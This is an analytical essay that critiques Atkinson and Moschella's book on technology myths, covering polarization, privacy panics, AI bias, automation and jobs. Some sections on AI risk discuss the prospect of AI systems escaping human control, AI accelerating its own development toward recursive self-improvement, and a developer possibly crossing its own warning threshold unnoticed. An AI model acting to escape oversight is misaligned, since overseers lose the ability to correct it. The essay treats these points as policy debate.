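# Technology Fears and Scapegoats: Robert Atkinson and David Moschella's case against AI and technology myths

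## The book, its authors and the reports it grew from

*Technology Fears and Scapegoats: 40 Myths about Privacy, Jobs, AI, and Today's Innovation Economy* is a 2024 book by Robert D. Atkinson and David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Palgrave Macmillan published it on 7 May 2024. Each of its forty chapters tries to rebut one widely repeated charge against technology or technology companies, which the authors call a myth. They conclude that technology's effect on society has been "overwhelmingly positive", as ITIF put it when announcing the book.

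*Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (Atkinson and Moschella, 2024) covers forty myths in 340 pages, including an introduction and a conclusion, or roughly eight pages a myth. Atkinson and Moschella wrote twenty chapters each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Six technology myths and the Big Tech-lash* (2024), a long interview with Moschella. The contents list on Perlego, an e-book retailer, shows four parts: "Society & Culture", "Technology & Big Tech", "Jobs & The Economy" and "Global Competition & Strategy".

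The myths that Atkinson and Moschella have discussed in interviews fall into a few groups. Several concern data: that technology is destroying individual privacy (No. 2 in the book), that the people in a dataset can always be re-identified, that your data is gold, and that data is the new oil. Others concern the industry and its speed, including the claims that the pace of change is accelerating (No. 11), that Big Tech faces no competition (No. 13) and that antitrust cases have been essential. The claim that social media is polarizing America is No. 3. Atkinson said that "a number of the myths" are about AI in Tews (2024), *Busting Tech Myths*, an interview published by the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank.

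### The authors and their institution

Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and was its president when the book came out. ITIF (2026) announced on 4 May 2026 that Daniel Castro, who had joined in 2007, was taking over as president, and Atkinson is now a senior fellow. His profile page, ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists a doctorate in city and regional planning, work at the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, the vice presidency of the Progressive Policy Institute and more than thirty appearances before Congress. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's gave him an advisory post. The format of the 2024 book was not new to him, since one of his earlier books, *Big is Beautiful* (2018), has the subtitle *Debunking the Mythology of Small Business*.

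Moschella, a nonresident senior fellow at ITIF, came to policy from market research. He spent more than a decade as head of worldwide research at IDC, which analyses the information technology market, and later ran research at the Leading Edge Forum, where he studied how digital technologies disrupt industries.

ITIF is a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan, and its donors include many of the companies that the book defends. Its *Our Supporters* page lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. When SiliconANGLE interviewed Moschella in September 2024, the interviewer began with six technology companies, each worth over a trillion dollars, as the firms that politicians and the public most like to attack: Meta, Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft. All six are on the list, Google through its parent company Alphabet, and so is the AI developer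 Anthropic. The list also includes drug makers, telephone companies, a railroad, and media groups such as Disney and NBCUniversal, which compete with the platforms for audiences. It gives no amounts and covers a single year, so it cannot show how much ITIF depended on any one company while Atkinson and Moschella were writing. The funding is a reason to check the book's factual claims against work by people independent of ITIF and its donors, though it does not make the book's arguments wrong.

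### Why they wrote it, and what they set out to prove

Moschella told SiliconANGLE that people had liked the technology business for most of his career, but that attitudes turned negative "around 2017" and had been getting worse ever since. He connected the change with Donald Trump's election and the Brexit referendum, both in 2016. He estimated that 90 percent of stories about AI dealt with its downsides and risks. He and Atkinson listed forty things "that people say all the time about the tech business" and set out to test them.

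This change of mood is usually called the techlash, a word that came second in Oxford's choice of word of the year for 2018. Oxford defines it as a strong negative reaction to the power of large technology companies. Atkinson, Brake and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"* that this was too narrow, because people were also turning against facial recognition, e-scooters and sidewalk delivery robots, regardless of who made them. They traced the mood partly to real events, including Russia's use of social media in the 2016 US election and the misuse of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and partly to pundits who had been issuing warnings for years.

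It is less clear how far the public shared in the techlash. Atkinson and colleagues held that elites, advocates and pundits were driving it and that most people still liked technology. They had some good evidence. In a 2019 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 73 percent of Americans trusted the technology sector, more than trusted any other industry. But they also cited Pew Research Center polling in which the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 68 percent in 2010 to 50 percent in 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 18 to 33 percent. It is hard to attribute a change that large among ordinary respondents to pundits alone. Moschella's later account, in which perceptions in general turned negative, fits it better.

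Atkinson and Moschella claim less about the forty charges than the word "myth" suggests. "We're not saying that these fears, these complaints, these scapegoats are wrong," Moschella said in the interview. They are saying that the charges are often "more wrong than right" and in many cases highly exaggerated. He had earlier told ITIF (2022) that critics mistake a few damaged trees for a sick forest. Finding some truth in a charge therefore does not refute the book, because they have already granted it. A charge that is more wrong than right may also still be right about something that needs a law. Moschella himself faults the industry for poor security, poor protection of children from harmful content, and a short-sighted dependence on China and Taiwan.

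The title names two kinds of mistake. A fear is a worry about harm that technology may do, and Moschella's example is the loss of privacy. Technology is a scapegoat when people blame it for a problem that has mainly other causes. Rebutting each mistake takes different evidence, because Atkinson and Moschella have to show that a feared harm is unlikely or small compared with the benefit, whereas in a case of scapegoating they have to show that something else caused the problem.

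### Polarization, the model case of a scapegoat

Moschella calls the charge that social media is polarizing America "overwhelmingly an issue of scapegoating". He had made the case at length two years before the book, in the ITIF essay *Now Can We Stop Saying It's Social Media That's Polarizing America?* (2022). There he listed ten other sources of division, including Trump, real disagreements over abortion, guns and immigration, distrust of institutions, a two-party system split close to 50/50, partisan cable news, the pandemic, and race. He wrote that each of the ten is more divisive than anything from the digital world, and he compared blaming social media with blaming plastic straws for the state of the oceans.

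His main historical argument is that America in the 1960s had an unpopular war, riots, assassinations, bombings and a bitter conflict between generations, "all without any help from digital technology". He argued that the country would still be polarized if every online forum were switched off today. He added in the SiliconANGLE interview that Trump divided people just as much after Twitter removed him as before.

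Moschella used campaign spending to answer the narrower charge that Russian propaganda on social media swung the 2016 election. By most estimates, he said, Russia spent perhaps $100,000 or $200,000 on bots and other propaganda, while the two campaigns spent over a billion dollars each. On those figures, each campaign spent at least 5,000 times as much as Russia. He saw no reason to believe the Russians were vastly better at persuasion, so he considered their effort negligible.

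Moschella argued that social media gets blamed for polarization partly because Facebook and Twitter rose to prominence in the same decade that polarization increased sharply, and partly because politicians, universities and the older media would rather accuse a newcomer than examine themselves. He found only one reason for the blame compelling, which was the part that online services have played in mass shootings, riots and threats against officials. He wanted policymakers to treat that as a matter of crime and stop talking about "extremism".

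The 1960s showed that a country can tear itself apart without social media, but that doesn't settle whether social media makes things worse now. Similarly, people died of lung disease before anyone sold cigarettes, which is little evidence about what cigarettes do. The spending comparison has a similar gap because it covers only what one foreign government paid. The more common complaint is about the ranking systems that choose which posts hundreds of millions of people see, and other Americans write most of those posts without being paid. Moschella also played down the platforms' reach by noting that only 20 percent of Americans used Twitter, but three years earlier Atkinson and colleagues had cited a Pew figure of 72 percent for social media as a whole.

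Moschella grants that social media "amplifies" division, so the dispute is over the size of the effect. An experiment could settle that, though history and budgets cannot, by changing what some people see in their feeds, leaving everyone else's alone, and comparing how the two groups come to feel about the other party. Moschella cites no such experiment in the essay or the interview, and he offers no measurements to support ranking the ten causes above everything digital. *New Evidence Shows Blaming Social Media for Political Polarization Is Misguided* (2023), a later ITIF commentary, more carefully states that there is "likely no single factor" primarily responsible for polarization in the United States. That claim is easier to defend, and it allows for social media as one cause among several.

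### The earlier reports

At ITIF, the idea that alarm about technology follows a pattern dates back to *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), a report by Castro and Alan McQuinn. It adapts the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's name for the rise and fall of excitement about new products, to describe the rise and fall of fear. In this account, privacy advocates first make outsized claims about the risks of a new technology. The news media spread those claims to policymakers and the public, and alarm climbs to a frenzy. The fear subsides as people use the product and come to understand it. Eventually everyone moves on, but memories fade and the cycle repeats with the next invention. A companion piece, ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), gives examples ranging from the portable Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones. In ITIF's *New Report Illustrates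 How Overheated Rhetoric Creates 'Privacy Panic Cycle'* (2015), Castro complained that people see through marketing hype but lack the same scepticism about warnings.

Castro and McQuinn argued that the panics did damage because unwarranted worry puts buyers off useful products and pushes governments into bad policy. Their consumer example was Google Glass, a head-mounted display that seven in ten consumers said they would not use because of privacy concerns. In government, American officials had delayed smart meters and electronic identification partly because of privacy campaigners.

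Google Glass is an awkward case for the model, though, because Google discontinued it before the public reached the stage of using it and calming down. Panic may have killed a good product, or customers may have correctly judged a bad one, and the model gives no way to tell which. Justified and unjustified fears also look alike at the start of any cycle. Even afterwards, a fear may have faded because it was groundless, because laws and design changes dealt with the problem, or because people got used to a loss. In *Privacy Panic Cycle*, the Canadian legal blog Slaw made a related objection that such panics are common but not necessarily baseless, and recommended comparing the new risks with those of existing technology.

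By October 2019 ITIF had widened the subject from privacy to technology in general. Atkinson, Castro and McQuinn were among the eight people who wrote the techlash guide, which is organized much like the later book. They divided 22 claims into societal and economic ones, starting with the claim that technology companies are destroying consumer privacy. For each, they gave examples of people making the claim, judged its merits and, where they thought it useful, proposed a remedy. They placed the claims in a long history of resistance to tunnels, the telegraph, the elevator and the Walkman, and recalled the "red-flag laws" that required someone to walk in front of an early automobile waving a flag. They recommended "tech realism", the view that technology drives human progress and sometimes poses problems that deserve a well-aimed response. They thought bans, taxes and very strict regulation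 were almost never the right response. The tone is not always so measured, and Atkinson and colleagues also wrote that "the mob is coming for innovation".

The book grew directly out of a series of short essays by Moschella, which ITIF's page for *Defending Digital* says "served as the first draft" of the book. In *Defending Digital Series*, Moschella (2022) set out to examine whether popular criticisms of the industry "hold water", and Atkinson said at the time that the aim was not to defend technology "reflexively or categorically". The essays came out about once a month. The first three covered misinformation in the older media, privacy, and the record of antitrust cases, and No. 22, on social media and democracy, appeared in September 2023.

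The essays on privacy, polarization, antitrust and data as the new oil have counterparts among the forty myths, and a March 2023 essay denying that digital disruption is speeding up anticipates myth No. 11. The series also covered AI. *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?* (Moschella, 2022) judges AI systems against fallible human decision-makers and cites a 2016 report by Atkinson on myths about AI. In June 2023 Moschella dismissed the warnings of existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

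Moschella wrote the series alone, so the largest addition in the book is Atkinson's half. The book also devotes one part to jobs and another to global competition. Its stated purpose is broader than that of the essays, which were meant to inform decisions about particular laws. The publisher presents the book as a guide to restoring "the West's belief in technological progress".

Both men have since continued to write about fear of technology. In a "post-techlash agenda" for the incoming Trump administration, dated December 2024, Moschella saw a chance to change the story from fear and blame to competitiveness and prosperity. Atkinson was less sure that the mood had passed. In October 2026 he published an essay on what he called "techno-doom panics", arguing that human brains are wired to react to uncertainty with fear before reasoning about it.

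## The claims that AI is dangerous and biased

Atkinson argued against fear of AI in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (2016), eight years before the book came out. He set out five myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. He wrote that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors", and answered the extermination myth by joking that people would be lucky to get a machine clever enough to make a sandwich.

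Atkinson argued that AI was progressing slowly, because chips were no longer speeding up as they had and AI outside deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had advanced only modestly. He thought machines and minds were such different systems that even major advances were very unlikely to produce human-level intelligence. If someone did build such a machine, he argued, people would stay in control of it, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He also thought slowing AI down would mean giving up large gains in incomes, health care and the environment, so governments should deal with risks if and when they arise.

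In HuffPost's *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of his argument, Atkinson named Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking among the people he was answering. He also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined a world of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children".

Atkinson supported work on AI safety. At a debate described in ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), he agreed that researchers should already be working on precautions. He worried that "doomsday scenarios" would dry up research money or provoke a backlash. A year later he asked governments to fund research into safer and more transparent AI.

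By 2024, the emphasis in Atkinson's interviews had largely moved from the points about chips and minds to the motives of people who warn about AI. In The Bill Walton Show's *Is Technology a Force for Good or Evil?*, an interview with him and Moschella, he listed extermination by AI among the book's myths and called it "just nonsense". He said that some of the best AI scientists agreed with him, though he named none. He also said that think tanks and advocacy groups warning about existential risk had received $600 million over four years, while ITIF's budget was around $5 million. Motives are also part of the book's method, since each chapter covers the issue and why it matters, who spreads the myth and why, the evidence against it, and a better way to think about it. The money may explain why policymakers hear so much about existential risk, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real,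 just as ITIF's corporate donors do not make its arguments wrong.

### Whether this fear will fade like earlier ones

Between the 2016 report and the book, ITIF added an argument from history. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) applied the panic cycle to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and music. They compared it with printed books, recorded sound and film. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murders, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro rejected the claim that this time is different. They cited old newspaper claims that bicycles drove people insane to rebut the technology critic Tristan Harris, who had said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared.

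This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, including some about AI. Grady and Castro point out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had predicted that superhuman machines would end humanity by 2021. But the history is weak evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction. Novels might corrupt readers' taste and gramophone records might put musicians out of work, but neither could kill everyone. We also couldn't have a record of a past alarm that ended in human extinction, because no one would have survived to write it.

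In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, drew on a wider list of past fears. He called AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He counts as a false alarm a pundit's 2019 statement that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Covid-19 killed 7 million by his count, but most people would still have been glad to heed that warning. Lewis also grants that nuclear weapons once posed a real existential threat. Since one technology could pose such a threat, whether AI does too depends on what it can do, not on how earlier fears turned out.

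Some fears faded because people acted on them. The American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942 and, as Grady and Castro describe, wound down the ban in return for royalties. They accept that many dangers never materialized because society and markets adapted. Yet they advise governments to hold off on any new law aimed at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle, when the public has stopped worrying. People can also get used to a loss, so public calm would be a poor signal to wait for, especially when the harm can't be undone.

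### How far off capable AI is

This part of Atkinson's 2016 case has held up worst. He discounted AI's progress because little was happening outside deep learning, but deep learning was enough to produce ChatGPT and its successors. In ITIF's *Remaining Realistic and Optimistic About the Promise of the Future* (2024), a podcast recorded shortly before the book appeared, he mocked the European competition chief Margrethe Vestager for comparing AI to the atomic bomb, saying he couldn't even get Siri or Alexa to answer him correctly. Those older voice assistants were the wrong systems to judge by, since ChatGPT had been out for more than a year and he called it the fastest-deployed technology in history in the same conversation.

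Grady and Castro likewise wrote that ChatGPT only parroted existing writing about chemistry. By autumn 2026, AI systems were helping to build their successors. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement was an index of benchmark results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding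 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Still, all of these estimates are above 1, which is inconsistent with slow progress.

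Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems, less than a year away. About a year of faster progress at one company is enough to refute Atkinson's forecast, but too little to support one as precise as this.

A better sceptical argument holds even if AI is powerful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society much as electricity did. New methods may arrive quickly, but organizations take decades to rebuild their work around them, which leaves time to notice harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than take drastic steps against a hypothetical superintelligence. If they are right, the dispute should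 be about how quickly people give AI power rather than how clever it is. METR's findings challenge their argument in one case, because AI developers can adopt their own tools almost at once. If AI does speed up its own development, it would do so at those companies.

### Whether people will stay in control

Atkinson's assurance that nobody would build unsafe AI rests on the market. He told Walton that a technology reaches the market only if people want to buy it, which means it has value. He also said that cars kill 30,000 people a year and that nobody would want to live without them. That risk is tolerable because each crash kills only a few people, and a century of crashes has taught engineers and lawmakers how to make driving safer. If an AI system escaped human control, there might be no second chance to make it safe. Atkinson also counts on lawsuits to keep companies in check, but people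 can sue only after the harm has happened, if they survive it.

He also compared AI to a hammer, which nobody would ban even though a murderer can use it as a club. Walton had asked him about deepfakes, and the comparison fits them well enough because they involve a person misusing a tool. It doesn't address the fear of losing control, which concerns systems that, unlike a hammer, pursue their own goals over many steps.

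Atkinson had heard this objection in person at the 2015 debate, where Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, said that it would be hard to give machines the right goals because people disagree about values. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that AI could be catastrophic if people handled it badly. Soares has since argued to the Carnegie Endowment that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligent AI.

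In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a developer that measures its models closely can cross its own warning threshold without knowing it, then "we would never build them unless they are largely safe" rests on the hope that developers can judge safety well.

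### What caution costs

Atkinson's policy follows from what he calls the innovation principle. Under this principle, a government lets a technology develop, sees what markets, voluntary efforts and lawsuits can fix, and regulates later if it must. Under the precautionary principle, as he explained it to Walton, a government instead regulates a technology before it understands it, just to be safe.

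Delay does cause harm. A diagnostic tool that arrives two years late helps no patients in those two years. But the harm is hard to measure, and Atkinson's allies sometimes overstate what they know about it. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSIS commentary, blames European digital rules for holding growth in countries such as France and Germany to a quarter of the American and Chinese rate. That figure cannot be right for both comparisons, because China grew several times as fast as the United States. These economies also differ in many ways besides digital regulation.

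The benefits a rule gives up also have to be weighed against the chance of disaster. Suppose a rule gives up 1 percent of everything people stand to gain from the future, but cuts the chance of losing all of it from 3 percent to 1 percent. People can then expect about 98 percent of the possible gain with the rule (0.99 × 0.99) and 97 percent without it, so the rule is worth having. If the risk were only 0.03 percent, the same rule would do more harm than good even if it removed the risk completely. Atkinson's argument about lost benefits therefore works only if the risk is tiny, and he needs his claims about slow progress and human control to show that.

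Grady and Castro add that a pause would only let adversaries push ahead. Atkinson made a similar point to Tews in July 2024, when he said that China has no "elite class of AI scientists" calling for a slowdown and that "the pedal is to the metal there". He was wrong about the scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two months earlier, they had written *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* for the journal *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned that unchecked AI could end in human extinction, and asked governments to be ready to halt development if necessary.

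Chinese officials have worried too. Grady and Castro themselves reported in 2023 that China's government had proposed rules for generative AI to address fears about it. A national AI safety framework from September 2024 lists the risk that AI might try to seize control from humans. China may still be developing AI as fast as it can, but that would undercut Atkinson's assurance that people build only what is safe, because developers in a race have less reason to wait until AI is safe.

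### AI bias and the comparative test

Atkinson argued in 2016 that AI will mostly be less biased than people. He wrote that an organization that wants to discriminate doesn't need AI to do it, and that a system that discriminates by accident usually reflects human decisions or biased data.

Moschella developed the point in his 2022 essay with an old joke about two campers and a bear. One camper puts on running shoes because he only has to outrun his friend. Similarly, Moschella argues, AI only has to be less biased than the people who would otherwise decide. This comparative test judges a technology against the realistic alternative rather than perfection. Moschella lists ten failings of experts, including relying on stereotypes, trusting their gut too much and being reluctant to admit mistakes, and he sees the results in criminal sentencing, medical diagnosis and hiring.

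Moschella concedes that AI bias is "undeniable". A machine-learning system is only as objective as its data, so it will repeat any historical bias in the data and perform poorly for underrepresented groups. A facial recognition system trained on too few images of people of colour will be worse at identifying them. Moschella compares this to a survey with a bad sample, which a competent pollster can fix. Developers can test a system by isolating race, gender or location, and then improve the data. He argues that human biases lie too deep in the mind for anyone to remove completely.

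More data can correct an unrepresentative sample more easily than it can correct a record of past discrimination. If a company rarely promoted women, a system trained on more of its records will learn the same pattern more precisely. Someone then has to decide what a fair result would be. Moschella predicted that society would expect developers to train systems towards socially desirable outcomes, replacing unconscious biases with deliberate ones. He overstates the contrast between AI and people, because an employer who can't remove a recruiter's biases can still hide the names on applications.

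Atkinson's favourite example is facial recognition. He told Walton that about a hundred companies submit systems to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, and that the top 20 show no statistically significant bias by race or gender. He complained that every headline still reported that NIST had found bias. But he also said that most of the companies were "not that good", so he and the headline writers may have been describing different parts of the same results. He proposed a sensible regulation that would make federal agencies buy only NIST-certified systems.

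Hiring is a harder case. For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned social identities. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than similarly qualified candidates, enough to shift the chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. No human recruiter could score that many résumés, so the experiment supports Moschella's view that machines are easier to check. It also found bias three years after he called the problem correctable. To apply the comparative test, researchers would need to have human recruiters score a sample of the same résumés.

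Even a system that passes this test can leave some people worse off. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten switch to one shared screening system that wrongly rejects only 15 percent. If 1,000 good applicants apply to all ten, wrong rejections fall from about 2,000 to 1,500. But the same 150 people receive all 1,500 rejections and cannot get a job at any of the ten employers, whereas before the switch almost certainly nobody was rejected by all ten.

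Real employers share some prejudices, so their mistakes overlap and the old arrangement would have shut out more people than this. If their mistakes overlapped completely, it would have shut out 200 people, and the shared system would be better in every respect. A shared system is also easier to repair, because one correction reaches all ten employers. But employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done, so they may never find the mistake. Moschella wrote that when AI decides on loans or school places, people may need at least as much recourse as they had before. For a rejected job applicant, that recourse was mostly the chance to apply somewhere else.

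## The claims that automation destroys jobs and that change is speeding up

People feared for their jobs long before AI. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) cite a survey of ten advanced and emerging economies in which most people expected automation to replace existing jobs and make work harder to find. Atkinson thinks society has become too unwilling to let anyone lose a job. On The Bill Walton Show, he said losing a job to technology and moving on to another is "American history". He feels bad for the elevator operators of 1960, but he is glad we no longer have them.

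ITIF's *Studies Show AI Triggers Delirium in Leading Experts* (2024), published five months after the book, lays out the economics behind this view. A company that automates can produce the same amount with fewer workers, so its costs fall. It may keep the saving as profit for a while, but its competitors soon automate too, and one of them cuts prices to win customers. Customers then have more money to spend on other things, and the businesses that sell those things hire people. For example, if an insurer uses AI to halve the labour it needs, its customers can spend what they save on vacations, restaurants and gyms.

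Atkinson argued in a statement to the US Senate that people who expect mass unemployment overlook this extra spending. He said they commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so every automated task permanently eliminates a job.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units of a product and sell them at $1 each, so there is one worker for every $10 of sales. A new machine doubles what each worker can make, competition halves the price to 50 cents, and people buy 1,414 units. Each worker now makes 20 units, so the industry needs about 71 workers and 29 lose their jobs. But buyers now spend $707 on the product, $293 less than before. If they spend that $293 on things that also take one worker for every $10 of sales, they create about 29 jobs elsewhere. There are still 100 jobs, and people have 414 more units of the product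 and $293 worth of other things.

The number of workers who have to move depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e, where e is the elasticity, the industry ends up with 100 × 2^(e − 1) workers. The example uses an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, sales double and nobody has to move, and at 1.5 the industry needs 141 workers and has to hire. Bessen (2020), in *Attitudes to technology*, likewise concludes that whether automation creates or destroys jobs depends more on demand than on technology. ITIF believes that most products have a fairly low elasticity, so it expects workers to leave the industries that automate.

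The total stays at 100 only under generous assumptions. The machine must cost nothing, and customers must get the whole saving and spend all of it on things that take just as much labour. The 29 workers must also be able to do the new jobs, at the same pay.

The cost of the machine matters a lot. Suppose a company replaces $290 of wages with a machine that costs $280. Customers save at most $10, which supports one job. The other $280 goes to the people who make and own the machine, and they may employ far fewer than 28 people with it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call inventions like this "so-so technology" and give the self-checkout till as an example. ITIF replies that self-checkout has kept grocery prices from rising as fast as they otherwise would have. That may be true, but the argument holds only if the saving is large, and a company will automate for a small one.

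### Moving to a new job

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) compares the pain of losing a job to a machine to sore muscles after a workout. The essay cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent had found work again, as had 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those back in full-time work earned at least as much as before.

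These numbers refute the idea that displaced workers never work again, but the outcomes are worse than muscle soreness. Some of the older people had probably retired, but few people retire before 55, and a quarter of the younger group had no job. If all 29 workers in the example were in the younger group, about seven would still be out of work. A minority of those who found full-time work took a pay cut.

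The harm to workers can also last a long time. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2019) compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations from 1850 to 2010 to identify which jobs each wave of inventions affected. They found that innovation was mostly associated with lower wages and employment for people already working in the related occupations. Frey (2020), in *Attitudes to Technology*, agrees with Atkinson that mass unemployment never came, but notes that the "short run" in which workers suffer has sometimes lasted for decades.

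Atkinson told Walton that perhaps the most pernicious myth is that innovation has not raised the average worker's living standards. He said pay has risen in line with productivity if you count benefits as well as wages and use the same price index for pay and productivity. That can only be true if workers' share of total income has stayed constant. Kogan and colleagues found that within industries, better technology went with higher productivity but a smaller share for workers. This does not show that technology made workers poorer, since they can still gain from a smaller share of a bigger total, but it does suggest that they don't automatically get the full benefit. Helper (2026) told Congress that robots offer factory workers a way out of low pay only if companies share the gains with them.

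ITIF wants governments to help people who lose their jobs. Its *False Alarmism* (2017) proposed letting people train while they collect unemployment insurance and giving workers savings accounts for education. ITIF objects to protecting the jobs themselves, partly because many are unpleasant. Its 2026 essay cites a study of taxi drivers in Cameroon in which 73 percent had suffered lower back pain in the previous year. This is a fair point, but drivers with back pain may still prefer the job to unemployment.

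### When AI can do the new work too

The 29 new jobs in the example go to people only if machines can't do them more cheaply. Farm workers replaced by tractors could find other work because tractors couldn't wait tables or nurse patients. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argued that other new technologies kept human labour valuable in the past, so automation did not hold back wages and employment. They thought policymakers would have to make sure this continued with AI.

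ITIF's 2024 essay argues that there will always be more work because human needs are "virtually infinite". But unlimited wants only mean that someone will want whatever the economy can make, and AI could still do most of the work of making it. People might keep some of the work if AI were scarce, but no employer would pay a person much more than it costs to have AI do the same job equally well. If that cost fell to $2 an hour, wages for that job would fall towards $2 an hour.

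The essay also attacks a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek, in which AI that can do everything quadruples US output to $100 trillion in 20 years while total wages stay at about $18 trillion. ITIF calls this absurd because nearly all the extra income would have to become profit, which competition would never allow. Competition does push prices down towards costs, but if machines do the work, those costs are mostly payments for chips, energy and land, so the income could go to the owners of these without any company having a monopoly. ITIF dismisses the idea that the money could go to rent because workers without raises couldn't pay more for housing, but companies could pay more for sites and power. Korinek's scenario may be unlikely, but ITIF's accounting doesn't rule it out.

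ITIF's optimism depends on AI being unable to do most jobs. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026) lists police officers, game wardens, priests, stonemasons, plumbers and flight attendants, and says AI "shows no sign" of being able to do most of the economy's work. The list is convincing for manual jobs and those that need a human presence, but less reassuring about office work. In *No One Talks About Too Much Automation Anymore* (2022), one of ITIF's *Defending Digital* essays, Moschella included legal services, accounting and customer service among the fields that had barely been automated. He wrote that many such jobs were still too complex for machines to do without human help, "at least for now". Two years later, ITIF used a law firm and an insurer's customer service department to illustrate what AI might automate.

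### American occupations since 1850

Atkinson's best historical evidence is in *False Alarmism*, which he wrote with John Wu, a research assistant at ITIF. They used census data to measure occupational churn, or how much the mix of jobs changes over a decade. They compared each occupation's growth with the growth of total employment. If total employment grew by 10 percent and the number of bakers by 4 percent, bakers counted as a change of 6 percent. They converted these differences into numbers of jobs, added them up, treating gains and losses alike, and divided the total by the number of jobs at the start of the decade.

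Churn was over 50 percent in the 1850s and 1860s and stayed above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980. It then fell to 14 percent in the 2000s and 6 percent between 2010 and 2015. These figures use the job categories of 1950, which could hide changes among newer occupations, so Atkinson and Wu recalculated churn using categories from 2010. It peaked at 46 percent in the 1960s and fell to 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent between 2010 and 2015.

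The latest figures are so low partly because they cover only five years. At the same pace, churn over a full decade would be about 12 percent using the old categories and 20 percent using the new ones, much the same as in the 2000s. Atkinson and Wu therefore show that churn was far lower after 2000 than in the mid-twentieth century, but not that it was still falling.

The 1960s support Atkinson's case better than the recent period of low churn does. Churn was at its postwar peak, yet productivity and median wages both grew by more than 30 percent. Janitors, freight and stock movers, house cleaners and secretaries accounted for 56 percent of net new jobs. New technology didn't create any of these occupations, so their growth fits the idea that people spend the savings from automation on other things. It also fits the finding that technology didn't directly create more jobs than it eliminated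 in any decade from 1850 to 2010. That finding relies on Atkinson and Wu's own judgements about which changes were due to technology, and they admit that some of those judgements could be wrong.

They also had to separate job losses caused by technology from those caused by trade. Moschella told Walton that people blame automation for damage caused by competition from China, and Atkinson said that a chapter of the book proves this with data. *False Alarmism* doesn't prove this, because Atkinson and Wu assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations in the 2000s.

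Their forecast was less successful than their history. They estimated that at most about 10 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. They also thought the economy was between waves of technology, in a lull that might last 20 to 25 years, but ChatGPT came out five years later.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

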